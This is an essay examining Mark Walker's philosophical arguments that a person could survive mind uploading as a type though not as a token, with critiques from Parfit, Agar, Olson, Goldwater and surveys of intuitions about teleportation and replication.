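# Mark Walker on personal identity and mind uploading

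## What Walker asks about uploading

Mind uploading is a proposed procedure in which a machine scans a person's brain and a computer then runs the recorded information, so that the result thinks and acts as the person did. Nobody has done this yet, but philosophers debate it because it sharpens the old question of what must continue for a person to go on existing. Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, has argued since 2011 that a person who uploads survives in one sense but not in another, and may have good reason to accept the loss.

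*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) opens with a customer at a kiosk late in the twenty-first century, one of thousands that a company named U-Upload runs. A scanner inventories the molecular building blocks of the customer's brain, destroying the brain in the process. The company loads this inventory and a general program for the laws of molecular interaction into a robotic brain that the customer has bought. After a few terrifying moments for the family, the robot stirs, says "It's me. I made it," and makes the kind of joke they have come to expect. The robot may be the customer, moved from carbon to silicon and now equipped with camera eyes and a voice synthesizer, or the customer may have died in the scanner, leaving the family with a robot that behaves like the dead person and claims to have that person's memories.

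The robot's first words cannot show whether the person survived uploading. A survivor would say "It's me", but so would a good enough copy, so the family has learned only that the scan was accurate. Strong sales at the kiosks would not settle the question either. Damien Broderick, introducing *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection of essays on machine minds that he edited with Blackford, calls the philosophical question moot in a sense. He expects people who believe they will persist as uploads to buy the service once it exists, and their uploads, who share their memories and dispositions, to have no reason to regret the purchase. That forecast may well be right, but it leaves open whether the buyers survive.

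### Three theses, two of them assumed

Walker argues that anyone who prefers the happier reading must hold three theses. One is that computers can support the properties that matter to personal identity. His candidates include thought, consciousness, emotion, creativity and empathy, but not facts about human digestion. The philosopher John Searle has long denied that a computer could think merely by running a program, and if he is right, the robot may have no mind. In a second introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, Russell Blackford explains this worry by comparing a computer model of a brain to one of a tornado. However detailed it is, the tornado model wrecks no houses, and the brain model might likewise produce no thoughts. The usual reply is that thinking, unlike wrecking houses, may be a kind of computation, in which case a machine that performs the same computation does think.

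Walker's next thesis is that a scanner could capture the information needed to emulate those properties of a given human being. Slicing a brain layer by layer changes the layers underneath, and flash-freezing it may destroy something essential. A dualist, who places conscious thought in a soul, will say that no brain scan could be enough. The dualist can still grant that computers might think, since God could give them souls too, but those souls would not be copied from anyone by a scanner.

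Uploading is still far off in practice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that no method had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single electrical spikes. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a wiring map of more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male fruit fly. Hobbyists soon used the map to make fly models play video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly.

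Walker's customer has paid for an emulation, so a chatbot with the right mannerisms would not count as success. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal workings; they call a model that matches the outputs in some other way a simulation. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

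That leaves the thesis that a person can survive the process. Even if computers think, the law grants them rights, and the scanner loses nothing important, one can still ask whether the customer has survived or U-Upload has only made a very good copy. One reason to suspect mere copying is that the company could load the same information into two robots, or into billions. Walker assumes the theses about computers and about capture, and argues only for survival. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) similarly treats the consciousness of an upload separately from its identity with the original person. The division is sensible, but it makes Walker's result conditional. If Searle is right, the process kills customers and leaves no one in their place, whichever theory of identity is correct.

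### Two accounts of survival

Much of the earlier debate about copying concerned biological copies, and Walker takes his main example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller presses a button to go to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell while destroying the brain and body. The record travels to Mars by radio, and a Replicator uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like the old ones. About an hour later, somebody wakes up on Mars and remembers pressing the button.

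The psychological account, which John Locke defended early on, holds that a person survives through continuity of memory, belief, desire and character. The person on Mars has all of that, so on this account the traveller has arrived. Walker calls the opposing view somaticism. It holds that a person survives only if the same body continues. For a somaticist, the traveller died on Earth, and the person on Mars is a few minutes old, with a lifetime of memories of things that happened to someone else.

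Somaticists, as Walker defines them, can disagree about whether someone left in a permanent vegetative state by a falling piano still exists. Those who think that having the same body is necessary but not sufficient for survival may say that the person has ceased to exist, although the body lives on. Those who think it is both necessary and sufficient will say that the person still exists, without any mental life. Both groups agree that no one survives the Teletransporter, because they think survival requires the old body, which is gone.

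The psychological account also comes in more than one strength. In his 2015 essay *Einstein, Faster-Than-Light Travel, And Death*, Walker adopts what he calls a weak version: X and Y are the same individual if overlapping sequences of psychological properties, such as intentions, memories, beliefs and abilities, connect them. The version is weak because it treats this overlap as sufficient for survival without claiming that it is necessary. Walker takes no position on whether a continuing body might be enough where psychology is missing, so he need not say that the piano's victim no longer exists. He disagrees with somaticism only about whether a continuing body is necessary. The two views cannot both be true, because the traveller to Mars meets Walker's sufficient condition but fails the somaticist's necessary one.

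### Two ways of being the same

Much of the trouble here comes from the ambiguity of the word "same". Two people whose new cars are exactly alike may say that they drive the same car, but there are two cars. Numerical identity is the stricter relation of being one and the same thing. gwern explains it in the LessWrong post *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker* by saying that each reader is numerically identical with himself or herself, and not with the pope.

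Suppose U-Upload loads one scan of a customer, O, into two robots, X and Y. If both were numerically identical with O, they would be identical with each other. But they are two robots in two rooms, so at most one of them can be O, and there seems to be no reason to favour either. This difficulty does not show when there is only one robot, which may be why the kiosk scene is easier to accept than a version with several robots.

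Walker uses the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher Charles Peirce drew in 1906. Someone counting the words in a manuscript will find about twenty occurrences of "the" on an ordinary page and count them as twenty words. In another sense, English has only one word "the". That single word is a type, an abstract kind, and the twenty occurrences are its tokens, or particular instances. *Hamlet* is also a type, and the copy on somebody's shelf is a token of it. The question of whether two people own the same book is therefore ambiguous, since it could be about the type or the token, and Walker thinks the same is true of questions about whether a replica is the same person.

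### The equivalency thesis

Parfit's traveller ends up in a human body, while U-Upload's customer ends up in a machine. Walker connects the two cases with what he calls the equivalency thesis: if a person could survive a move to another human body, a person could survive a move to a computer body.

Walker illustrates a move between human bodies with an old episode of *Star Trek* in which Captain Kirk and a jilted former lover, Janice Lester, wake up in each other's bodies. The episode appears to show translucent souls changing places. Walker replaces the souls with a scanner and nanobots (robots on the scale of molecules). The scanner records both brains, and the nanobots rearrange the material already in each brain until it encodes the other person's memories, personality and abilities, with no tissue passing between the two heads.

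Walker has two reasons for introducing the thesis. First, it is meant to help readers avoid substratism, his word for treating beings as morally inferior because of the material they are made of. Nobody would accept an argument that people cannot move between bodies because they might then acquire an inferior skin colour, and he thinks appeals to the inferiority of silicon should be rejected too. Second, the thesis saves work. Philosophers have studied transfers between human bodies extensively, and if the thesis holds, what they have learned also applies to uploading.

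Neither consideration shows that the thesis is true. The point about substratism concerns moral worth, and Walker allows that someone could, without prejudice, regard a certain substrate as essential to who a person is. If that substrate is carbon in general, a person could survive a move into another human body but not into a robot, which would be a counterexample to the equivalency thesis. It would save labour if the older literature carried over, but that is not evidence that it does.

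The equivalency thesis rests on Walker's assumption about computers, and his wording of that assumption shifts. He first says that computers can support "the important properties constitutive of personal identity", and gives thought and consciousness as examples. When he reaches the thesis, he says he has assumed that computers can have all the types of property necessary for personal identity. Showing that computers can think and be conscious would not establish the thesis, since carbon might also be necessary. The broader assumption establishes it almost at once, because it rules out any necessary type of property that only carbon could supply.

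gwern makes a similar complaint. At first gwern suspected that the thesis either begged the basic question or added nothing to the argument. After reading on, gwern kept only the second charge, because Walker barely uses the thesis and his examples against somaticism do not need it. gwern also tries reading the thesis as a claim about every individual thing, and asks how anyone would upload a bowl of water, a burning stick or a diamond. Those cases seem irrelevant, because Walker is talking about persons and has already assumed that a computer can have what matters in a person. gwern anticipates a similar reply, that a correct emulation would have whatever properties are necessary, and answers that this begs the question again.

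Gwern seems to be wrong that the equivalency thesis is idle. Walker's examples against somaticism concern replicas in flesh, built molecule for molecule. They can stand without the thesis, but then they establish nothing about a robot, which is the paper's subject. Walker needs a premise that connects flesh to silicon, and the equivalency thesis is the one he offers. The charge of begging the question is harder to answer, because the thesis assumes without argument that a person is not essentially a carbon-based creature.

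A somaticist can accept Walker's thesis because it is a conditional, and somaticists deny that anyone survives a move to another body in the first place. To change their minds, Walker has to use cases about biological bodies.

### The writings, 2011 to 2020

Walker's 2011 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies publishes. A Brain Preservation Foundation biography lists him as a member of the institute's board of directors and the journal's editorial board, so he was writing for readers who already took uploading seriously.

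"Uploading and Personal Identity", a 2014 chapter on pages 161 to 177 of *Intelligence Unbound*, is largely the same work as the 2011 paper. Blackford, who co-edited the book, was also the journal's editor-in-chief. The chapter's abstract on PhilArchive repeats the 2011 claim that uploading preserves identity "of a certain sort", then gives the equivalency thesis and the same two reasons for it in nearly the same words. The section headings also follow those of 2011, from "Uploading: prospects and perils" to "Should I upload?", except that the chapter has no heading for the 2011 section against somaticism on grounds of practical ethics, where Walker asked how murderers might behave if the law treated a replica as a new person.

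Other chapters in the book are less favorable to uploading. Massimo Pigliucci attacks the computational theory of mind, and with it the thesis about computers that Walker assumes. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, according to their abstract on PhilArchive, find good reason for pessimism about whether destructive uploading preserves identity, even when it is gradual. Nicholas Agar, whom Walker thanked for his help in 2011, argues in the chapter immediately before Walker's that uploading is imprudent.

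In the 2015 essay, Walker uses a thought experiment without computers. Twin sisters, one on Earth and one on a space station orbiting Saturn, exchange brain states by radio and appear to change places. Walker argues from this that persons are not wholly physical and that a person may survive the death of their body. He returned to uploads in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), published in *Philosophy and Technology*. He contends in that paper that any account of identity on which one person cannot become two is deeply problematic, especially for theories of criminal punishment.

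## Whether survival requires the same body

Parfit's traveller gives up a body to save only a few weeks on a spaceship. Walker doubts that people would trade even a wedding ring for an exact copy for so small a benefit. In his first case against somaticism, in the 2011 paper, he therefore attaches a severe disadvantage to keeping the old body.

### A stroke or a replica

Walker imagines that the Vorlons, an advanced alien species from the television series *Babylon 5* who can see into the future, warn an academic that within twelve hours a massive stroke will rob her of many memories, impair her intelligence and end her career. They cannot prevent the stroke, but they can build a replica that matches her down to the molecule, except that its arteries are healthy. They insist that only one of the two bodies may live, and she must choose between them tonight.

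Most people Walker has asked would rather have the replica live. Set out in steps, his argument from that choice is this:

1. Either the original lives on with brain damage or the healthy replica lives, but not both.
2. The academic chooses from purely selfish motives.
3. If there were no replica, she would rather live with the damage than die.
4. She chooses the replica.
5. A selfish person who prefers a damaged life to death would choose the replica only if she thought she would survive as the replica.
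6. So she thinks she would survive as the replica, although her old body dies.

Walker stipulates that the woman in his example has a selfish motive, because otherwise she might choose the replica to spare her family a burden. In the 2015 essay, he compares that sort of choice to jumping on a grenade to save one's platoon. He also stipulates that she prefers a damaged life to death, because otherwise she might simply be choosing to die. She might also care more about her unfinished novel than about her life, and a replica could finish the novel. Walker therefore supposes that she most wants to finish it herself, and would rather leave it unfinished than have someone else complete it.

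The argument shows only what the academic believes. Walker must also assume that such beliefs are evidence about survival, and a somaticist can reply that she is wrong and would die. Walker concedes that the case will not persuade everyone, and mentions the somaticist in a dialogue by the philosopher John Perry who accepts death rather than give up the view.

A more serious objection comes from a commenter on gwern's post, who would accept the Vorlons' offer without thinking that the replica is the same person. The commenter says that some things are more important than numerical identity. Parfit held a developed version of this view. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) explains that he thought what matters in survival is "Relation R", psychological connectedness with the right kind of cause. Relation R and identity normally go together, but not if one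 person splits into two equally good continuers. The original cannot be identical with both, yet has reason to care about both. Someone who agrees with Parfit could rank a healthy replica above a damaged original, and a damaged original above no continuer at all, without supposing that she would be the replica. She satisfies all of Walker's stipulations, so the fifth step is false.

Walker could rule out a follower of Parfit who picks the replica by insisting that the choice is selfish, but only if selfish people care solely about the individual who is numerically identical with themselves. But the people Walker asked may well have answered as she would, and he cannot tell how many of them would still choose the replica under so strict a rule. If selfishness is just the special concern that people normally have for their own futures, she can feel it for a replica. The supposition about the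 novel has the same trouble, since whether the replica would be "someone else" is the question at issue. Her preference for a damaged life over death does not help Walker either, because it concerns a death that leaves no replica behind.

Walker comes close to granting the point. In a note on a related objection by Patrick Hopkins, he writes that "exact similarity" may be "all the identity we may want in certain cases", and gives the stroke case as an example. If so, the case cannot show that the academic survives, though it does suggest that many people, under enough pressure, care more about their psychology than their bodies.

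The 2015 essay also argues from another person's point of view, using the twins who exchange brain states between Earth and Saturn. Sara's husband learns a year later that his wife came home in her sister's body. He denies having committed adultery, saying that he married her for her keen mind and sparkling personality. Most people would probably sympathise, but a somaticist can reply that he has described what he loves in Sara, and that a different woman might have the same qualities.

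### Replaced every night

Walker's other case supposes that people's bodies have already been replaced many times. Every night, while people sleep, nanobots scan their bodies, an alien ship beams down molecule-for-molecule copies, and the old bodies vanish. Physicists find out because neutrino levels jump whenever the psychologists next door run a sleep experiment. A hologram of an alien called a Vorlon then explains that an ancient war left behind radiation that kills higher intelligences within three days, and that the nightly replacement keeps humanity alive.

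A somaticist has to say that everyone in this world is less than a day old. Walker expects hardly anyone to believe this. People who learned the truth would still look after their children, drive on their old licences and teach with degrees that took years to earn.

Both this procedure and the Teletransporter destroy the old body, yet people balk only at the Teletransporter. Walker concludes that they are put off by fear of the unknown rather than by the loss of the body. Someone facing the Teletransporter wonders whether it will work and whether the person on Mars will think and act as expected. A philosopher's assurance does not fully remove that doubt, but billions of past successes would. In 2015 he added a version in which the aliens keep each original alive for up to an hour, explain that its life will continue on Earth in another body, and then eat it. Walker reports that students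 accept even this kind of branching far more readily as an old routine than as a future possibility, and says that somaticists have no explanation for the difference.

A commenter on gwern's post draws an analogy with gold, the element with atomic number 79. Suppose aliens called the Vorlons announce that atomic numbers have been fluctuating, so that the yellow metal in people's rings is now number 75 and bismuth is number 79. The rings would still be gold, because in that world "gold" would always have referred to whatever stayed constant in the yellow metal. It does not follow that gold in the real world is anything other than element 79. Similarly, if aliens had always replaced everyone's body at night, "same person" would already refer to whatever continues through the replacement. In the real world, bodies last from one day to the next, and the phrase may refer to something that includes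 the body. The verdict that people survive replacement in the aliens' world therefore does not carry over to ours.

This seems right as far as it goes, but a somaticist who uses it gives up the claim that surviving in a new body is a contradiction in terms. Chemists had to discover the atomic number of gold because nobody can work it out from the meaning of the word. If bodily continuity is like that, somaticists need a reason to think that the body is to persons what atomic number is to gold. They might say that a continuing brain in fact keeps memory and character going from day to day. That is a reasonable start, but they would still need to explain why something else could not do the same.

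Another commenter objects that Walker's story assumes the psychological account, because it describes people whom aliens replace. A somaticist would instead describe a series of unrelated one-day-old people with false memories. That version would sound more like news that the whole world came into existence last night, and Walker does not report trying it on his students. This worry is old. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes how the philosopher Bernard Williams presented some cases in which only psychology continues and others in which only the body does. He predicted that readers would judge the person to follow whichever one continued.

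### Surveys and experiments

Walker offers little evidence about what people think. In 2011 he calls his survey of students and friends "extremely limited and informal". In 2015 he reports that at least half of his first-year students think the person on Mars is a mere replica, and that almost all people without a prior theory deny being one day old in the nightly case. He gives no counts and no record of the wording.

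Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking professional philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,575 of them answered a question about a teletransporter that uses new matter. Of these, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, 40 percent towards death, and about a quarter gave another answer. On uploading, 27 percent of 1,016 respondents favoured survival and 54 percent death. Yet 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity in general, against 19 percent for a biological one.

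It is unclear whether the extra pessimism about uploading is evidence against the equivalency thesis, because a philosopher could doubt that an emulation has a mind at all. Two thirds of those who answered a question about Searle's Chinese room (a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read) said that it does not understand. Walker assumes that an emulation has a mind, but the survey question did not include that assumption.

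Ordinary people can be much more willing to accept that a person survives teleportation. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Weaver and Turri gave 100 Americans a story about Derek, who has a teleporter at home. Half read that he used it to visit his wife on Venus, leaving his house on Earth empty, and 86 percent of them said that Derek hugged his wife. The others read that one figure stepped out at his wife's home on Venus and another at his mother's on Mars, and 70 percent of them said that Derek hugged both women. A second experiment, with 101 people, used a story in which surgeons put the halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies. Of those who read about both bodies, 73 percent gave the same answer.

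The result for the single trip fits Walker's explanation quite well, since the machine is a household appliance and someone else takes the risk. But De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked people about themselves and got very different answers. In a scenario uncomfortably close to U-Upload's procedure, participants imagined that scientists make a perfect copy of them, kill the original, and wake the copy. Only 11 percent said the copy was them, and another 13 percent said both were. The rest would not identify with the copy, although it was the only one left alive.

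When a few added sentences described waking up as the copy, with the feeling of having just switched bodies, 29 percent chose the copy and 32 percent chose both. The share who identified with the copy in some way rose from about a quarter to about three fifths, although what happened to the two bodies had not changed. Walker is right, then, that it matters how the story is told, but he has no reason to trust his own version over a somaticist's. Even studies of other questions have to choose a version. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, which measured approval of uploading, used a story in which the researcher's body collapses and he then wakes up inside the computer. A somaticist would object that the word "he" assumes the researcher has survived without his body.

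De Freitas and Rips also doubt that people think one person can be two. They gave 269 participants a story in which Derek steps out at both a friend's and a relative's house. When asked who Derek was, 62 percent said both, and 57 percent said both when asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife. In another experiment, 103 people tried to imagine being in two houses at once, and only 26 percent felt that they were two consciousnesses. De Freitas and Rips infer that people do not mentally represent a person as two, even if they say they do. However, the drop of five points is small, and people can fail to picture two viewpoints without denying that one person could have them. De Freitas and Rips themselves note that nobody can visualise four dimensions, though plenty of people believe in them.

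Such answers may not concern numerical identity. *One—But Not the Same* notes that someone can leave open whether an old man is the "same person" he was as a boy, yet still count him as one individual by using a single pronoun for him throughout. The broadest support for Walker comes from a study by Woike and colleagues, in which 1,525 participants divided compensation or settled an inheritance after a hypothetical accident had split one person into two. Most followed memory, personality and psychology but gave some weight to the body and social ties, which is roughly the order of importance that the stroke case suggests.

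### Choosing to upload

A healthy customer of U-Upload has much more to lose than the academic facing a stroke, who has little, and Walker admits that even a successful upload means losing the original token. In return, the customer gets a backup and an upgrade. If a piano falls on the robot, someone can load the latest copy into a spare body. In the 2015 essay, Evelyn scans herself two hours before trying to disarm a bomb on a space station and sends the record to Earth. The bomb destroys the station and her body, but on Walker's account she survives, waking on Earth in an identical new body and having lost only those two hours. An upload might also see infrared light and X-rays, or add memory and processing power almost without limit. Walker argues that it might be rational to give up the token for these benefits if they are real, but he does not argue that they are.

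As an illustration, let p be the chance of surviving as a type, U the value of uploaded life, c the discount for losing the token, and B the value of staying biological. If failure is worth nothing, the customer should upload when p(U − c) > B. With the invented values U = 200, c = 40 and B = 100, the customer should upload if p is above 0.625. A somaticist would set c equal to U, because she thinks uploading leaves nothing of value to the customer.

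Walker's arguments bear on only part of p, the probability that the customer survives. Survival requires that computers can have minds, that the scanner captures enough, and that a person can survive the transfer. If each condition has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, p is about 0.51, which is too low. If Walker proved beyond doubt that people can survive the transfer, p would rise to 0.64, which is barely enough.

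Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues from doubt about whether computers can think. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's wager on God. A person who uploads gets a longer and cleverer life if the inventor Ray Kurzweil is right that computers can think, but dies and leaves a mindless machine behind if Searle is right that they cannot. A person who refuses goes on living in either case. Even someone who is 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view must allow a 20 percent chance that uploading would kill them, and Agar thinks this much doubt, or less, makes uploading irrational. He defended the same conclusion in his 2014 chapter.

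In the illustration, a customer with p = 0.8 should still upload unless U − c is below 125. So Agar has to show that uploaded life is not much better than the alternative. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy lives before anyone can upload, along with implants that leave the brain in place. He also argues that huge gains are worth less to people than their size suggests. Few people would swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the expected payout is the same. Radical enhancement might be unwelcome if it left parents no longer caring about their children. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not justify his claim that uploading would be irrational for anyone less than certain, since he grants that the rewards are finite and that the probabilities therefore matter.

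Agar makes an exception for people with a terminal illness and thanks Walker for the point. If B falls to 5 in the illustration, a chance just above 3 percent is enough.

The wager is an objection to the thesis about computers that Walker assumes, so it does not affect his metaphysics. That point is enough to defend the claim that people can survive uploading, but it does not help someone deciding whether to upload, who still faces the risk that the thesis is false. Agar's figure of 20 percent for that risk is not unreasonably high. In a PhilPapers survey, 39 percent of respondents leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent leaned against it.

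Others have attacked the wager itself. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) follows a debate between Agar and the philosopher Neil Levy in the journal *AI and Society*. Levy objects, according to an account published by the IEET, that Agar's principle of choice fails to guide action properly. He takes no view on whether uploading would be rational. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a commenter replies that if an undetectable risk of losing one's mind counts against uploading, someone could equally propose that minds annihilate themselves undetectably unless people upload. The two risks are not on a par, though, because Searle has an argument for his.

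The commenter is right that nobody could detect the loss. Agar points out that uploads would insist they were conscious, and that Searle expects this. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to find itself running on a computer. The uploads' testimony would therefore mostly repeat what the customers thought before uploading.

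The same survey report raises a danger that neither Walker's benefits nor Agar's wager includes. Whoever controls the operating system controls the upload, and may not care about its interests. In that case U could be negative, and a customer who expects to survive as the upload has more reason to worry about this danger than one who doesn't.

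## Persons as types and tokens

If U-Upload can fill one robot from a customer's scan, it can fill a thousand, and all of them will wake up claiming to be the customer. Walker thinks this is probably the best support somaticism has. He sets it out as the no-branching argument, in which O is the original and X, Y and Z are replicas:

- P1: X, Y and Z are not numerically identical with one another.
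- P2: Preserving personal identity requires preserving numerical identity.
- C: So not all of the replicas preserve the personal identity of O.

Walker distinguishes this objection from a weaker one, that a thousand replicas will soon differ because they cannot all leave in the same cab. He answers that they might all wake at the same instant in identical rooms, and that we cannot infer who they are at that instant from later differences. That is true, but people live longer than an instant, and the later differences matter more than he allows.

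Walker replies that the main argument uses "identical" ambiguously, and he illustrates this with Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript of *Hamlet* and later copies of it. If the argument concerns tokens, P1 is true because the copies are different objects, but P2 is false because people still read the play even though the manuscript disappeared long ago. If the argument concerns types, P1 is false because two people who bought their copies at different shops are reading the same play.

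That answers the argument for plays, but persons may not be like plays. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) contrasts a novelist, who can be content if new copies of a book circulate after the old ones burn, with a painter whose canvas burns and who will not be content with even an exact copy. If Walker had used the *Mona Lisa* as his example, P2 would have been true of tokens and the no-branching argument would have succeeded. He therefore needs a reason to class persons with plays, and his only reasons are his cases against somaticism, such as the stroke and the nightly replacement. The distinction between types and tokens shows how one person could survive in many copies without contradiction, but it adds no new evidence that anyone survives.

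Walker holds that somaticism is right about tokens and the psychological account is right about types. If a scanner destroys his body and a machine makes a thousand replicas, one token has ended, a thousand have begun, and a single type has existed throughout. He does not think he needs to provide a special theory of abstract objects. Any theory that explains how two people can read the same play will also work for persons, he thinks, even a nominalist theory, which denies that abstract objects exist.

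He claims five results for the account:

1. People hesitate at the Teletransporter because they would lose a token merely to avoid a few weeks on a spaceship.
2. The academic facing a stroke can rationally choose the replica, which is the same type and in better shape than the old token would be.
3. People whose bodies aliens replace every night would feel little threat, since each token they lose is only a day old.
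4. If the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, he has a better claim to be the original than the replica on Mars, because he is the same token as well as the same type.
5. If the scanner destroys the original and several replicas wake up, nobody has to choose among them. Each is the same type as the original and none is the same token.

The last two are real advantages. The first two are less impressive, because Walker does not say how much a token is worth. If people had refused both the Teletransporter and the healthy replica, he could have said that they valued their tokens more than he had supposed. If they had accepted both, he could have said that they valued them less.

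### One continuer or several

Walker also argues against the no-branching view. Suppose a machine destroys O's body and creates X, Y and Z. Someone who rejects branching must say either that O is none of them or that O is exactly one of them. Walker calls the first answer "simply somaticism in disguise". He considers the second arbitrary, because nothing intrinsic distinguishes the three, and compares it to holding a lottery to decide which copy of *Hamlet* is the real one.

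The charge of disguise fails. A philosopher can hold that O survives if there is one replica and does not survive if there are three. When there are three, she agrees with the somaticist. When there is one, she says that the traveller has reached Mars, which every somaticist denies. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, calls this the most common solution to the branching problem and names the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker among its defenders. (David Lewis preferred to say that two people had shared the original body all along.)

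A drawback of the view is that it makes a person's survival depend on what happens elsewhere. Olson points out that a second upload has no causal effect on the first, so it is odd that it should determine whether the person lives or dies. The problem is worse if a scanner copies someone's brain to a computer and leaves the brain unharmed. There are then two continuers, so the view implies that a procedure much like an MRI scan has killed the patient. Martians might be scanning a speaker right now, in which case she will cease to exist mid-sentence and a new person with her memories will finish the sentence. A defender can add that when there are two continuers, the one with the old body is the original person, but she then has to explain why the body matters only in those cases.

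These consequences are a better objection to the no-branching view than the one Walker gives. His account avoids them for types, since printing a second copy of *Hamlet* does no harm to the first, but not for tokens. Elsewhere in the 2011 paper, Walker notes that most people think a dining table survives if a meteor smashes half of it and carpenters replace that half. He then imagines siblings who saw the table down the middle and each have the missing half rebuilt. Both resulting tables have as good a claim to be the original as the repaired table in the meteor case. Bodies might divide in the same way, so Parfit (1984) includes a condition against branching in his statement of the physical criterion of identity in *Reasons and Persons*. Walker needs such a condition too, because he is now a somaticist about tokens.

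### Whether the token matters

Parfit continues his Teletransporter story with a new scanner that leaves the traveller's brain and body in place but damages his heart, so that he has a few days to live. The traveller talks by two-way television to his Replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit grants that these seem clearly to be two people, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. But he denies that the traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, and says that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

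Walker takes Parfit to hold that only the type matters, whereas Walker thinks both type and token matter. This reading of Parfit needs some care because, according to Goldwater, Parfit objected to the idea that a person is a type. He argued that it is inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person, and that a type could not love anyone back. Parfit can think that psychological continuity is what matters without thinking that the traveller is an abstract object. Where there is only one Replica, Parfit regards "the same person, or someone exactly similar?" as an empty question, because anyone who knows the physical and psychological facts already knows everything there is to know. Walker answers that the Replica is the same person as a type but not as a token, and he counts the difference in token as a loss.

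One of Olson's examples supports Walker here. Kidnappers are going to scan a man's brain without harming it, create a computer person from the scan, and torture one of the two. They let the man choose which. If only psychology mattered, he ought to be indifferent. But in his place, Olson would far rather they tortured the computer person, even if he were completely selfish, and most people would surely agree. On Walker's account the man has a reason for this preference, since only one of the possible victims shares his token. But Olson suspects that a completely selfish man would not care about the computer person at all. If so, sharing a type would not matter.

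Walker's explanation of the nightly replacement case, the third result on his list, is less helpful to him. He compares losing a day-old token with losing a copy of *Hamlet* bought yesterday, which would upset him less than losing the copy he had as an undergraduate, because the old copy has sentimental value. But Walker also reports that Parfit considered attachment to one's body merely sentimental, like attachment to a wedding ring, and irrelevant to personal identity. If losing a token is like losing an old copy of *Hamlet*, Parfit seems to be right about that attachment.

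Bernard Williams had considered something like Walker's proposal by 1973, as Walker acknowledges. Williams thought that our present conception of love would begin to break down in a world where several replicas of the beloved existed at once. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit agreed about that world, but thought love could go on as before where replication does not branch. *What Matters in Love* (2018) traces the disagreement to Parfit's failure to see that Williams was talking mainly about love and not about identity.

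Goldwater finds nothing wrong with loving a type, since people love symphonies and not just performances of them. If one person is a type, everyone is, so the lover and the beloved are equally capable of returning love. Walker can plausibly say that people love both the type and the token, but that would not settle what Sara's husband should do if there were two of her.

### What does the thinking

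Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher at Millsaps College, objects that exact similarity is not the same as identity. Walker replies that if he and Hopkins each read a copy of *Hamlet*, they are reading the same play, not two exactly similar plays. He is right about the play, but Hopkins could agree and still say that a person is more like a single paperback, which someone can destroy while other copies survive.

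The New Atlantis (2010) reports a talk in which Hopkins imagined a gunman who has copied his victim's mind into another room and now threatens to shoot him. The victim might console himself that he will go to sleep here and wake up there. Then the gunman says he was joking and will not shoot. The mind in the other room can hardly be the victim now, yet its relation to him is the same as it was a moment ago. Anyone who thinks a person can have only one continuer must therefore accept the awkward conclusion that the gunman's change of plan determines who is in the other room. Walker can agree with Hopkins that the relation has not changed, because on his view the mind in the other room is another token of the same type whether or not the gunman fires.

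Hopkins also thinks that talk of "transferring" a mind is misleading, according to an IEET essay. Walker's 2011 account does not depend on this metaphor, since nobody transfers *Hamlet* from one book to another.

Olson's more serious objection is that persons cannot be patterns, because people change and do things, such as waking, sleeping and thinking, and patterns do not. When someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become circular. Olson admits that if persons were patterns, double uploading would raise no difficulty, because one pattern can be present in two computers. People can be instances of patterns, but so can stones and shoes, and being an instance of a pattern does not enable a person to move into a computer.

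Goldwater offers two replies but does not claim they are decisive. The first is that authors revise books, not just copies of them, so some abstract objects do change. Olson could answer that the author has replaced one text with another. The second is that an abstract person might think by way of a body, much as a believer in immaterial souls can say "I run fast" although only the body runs. This reply suits Walker better, because his view already includes tokens that can do the thinking. But if the token does the thinking, it is also the token that wonders at the kiosk whether it will survive, and Walker holds that the token will not.

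Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract. He compares it to a fax machine, which sends instructions for printing another sheet while the original stays where it is. Uploading likewise sends only information, so it can preserve a person only if the person is that information and not whatever stores it. This fits well with Walker's view that uploading preserves an abstract type and no concrete token. But the argument is conditional, so it does not show that persons are abstract, and Goldwater takes no position on whether they are.

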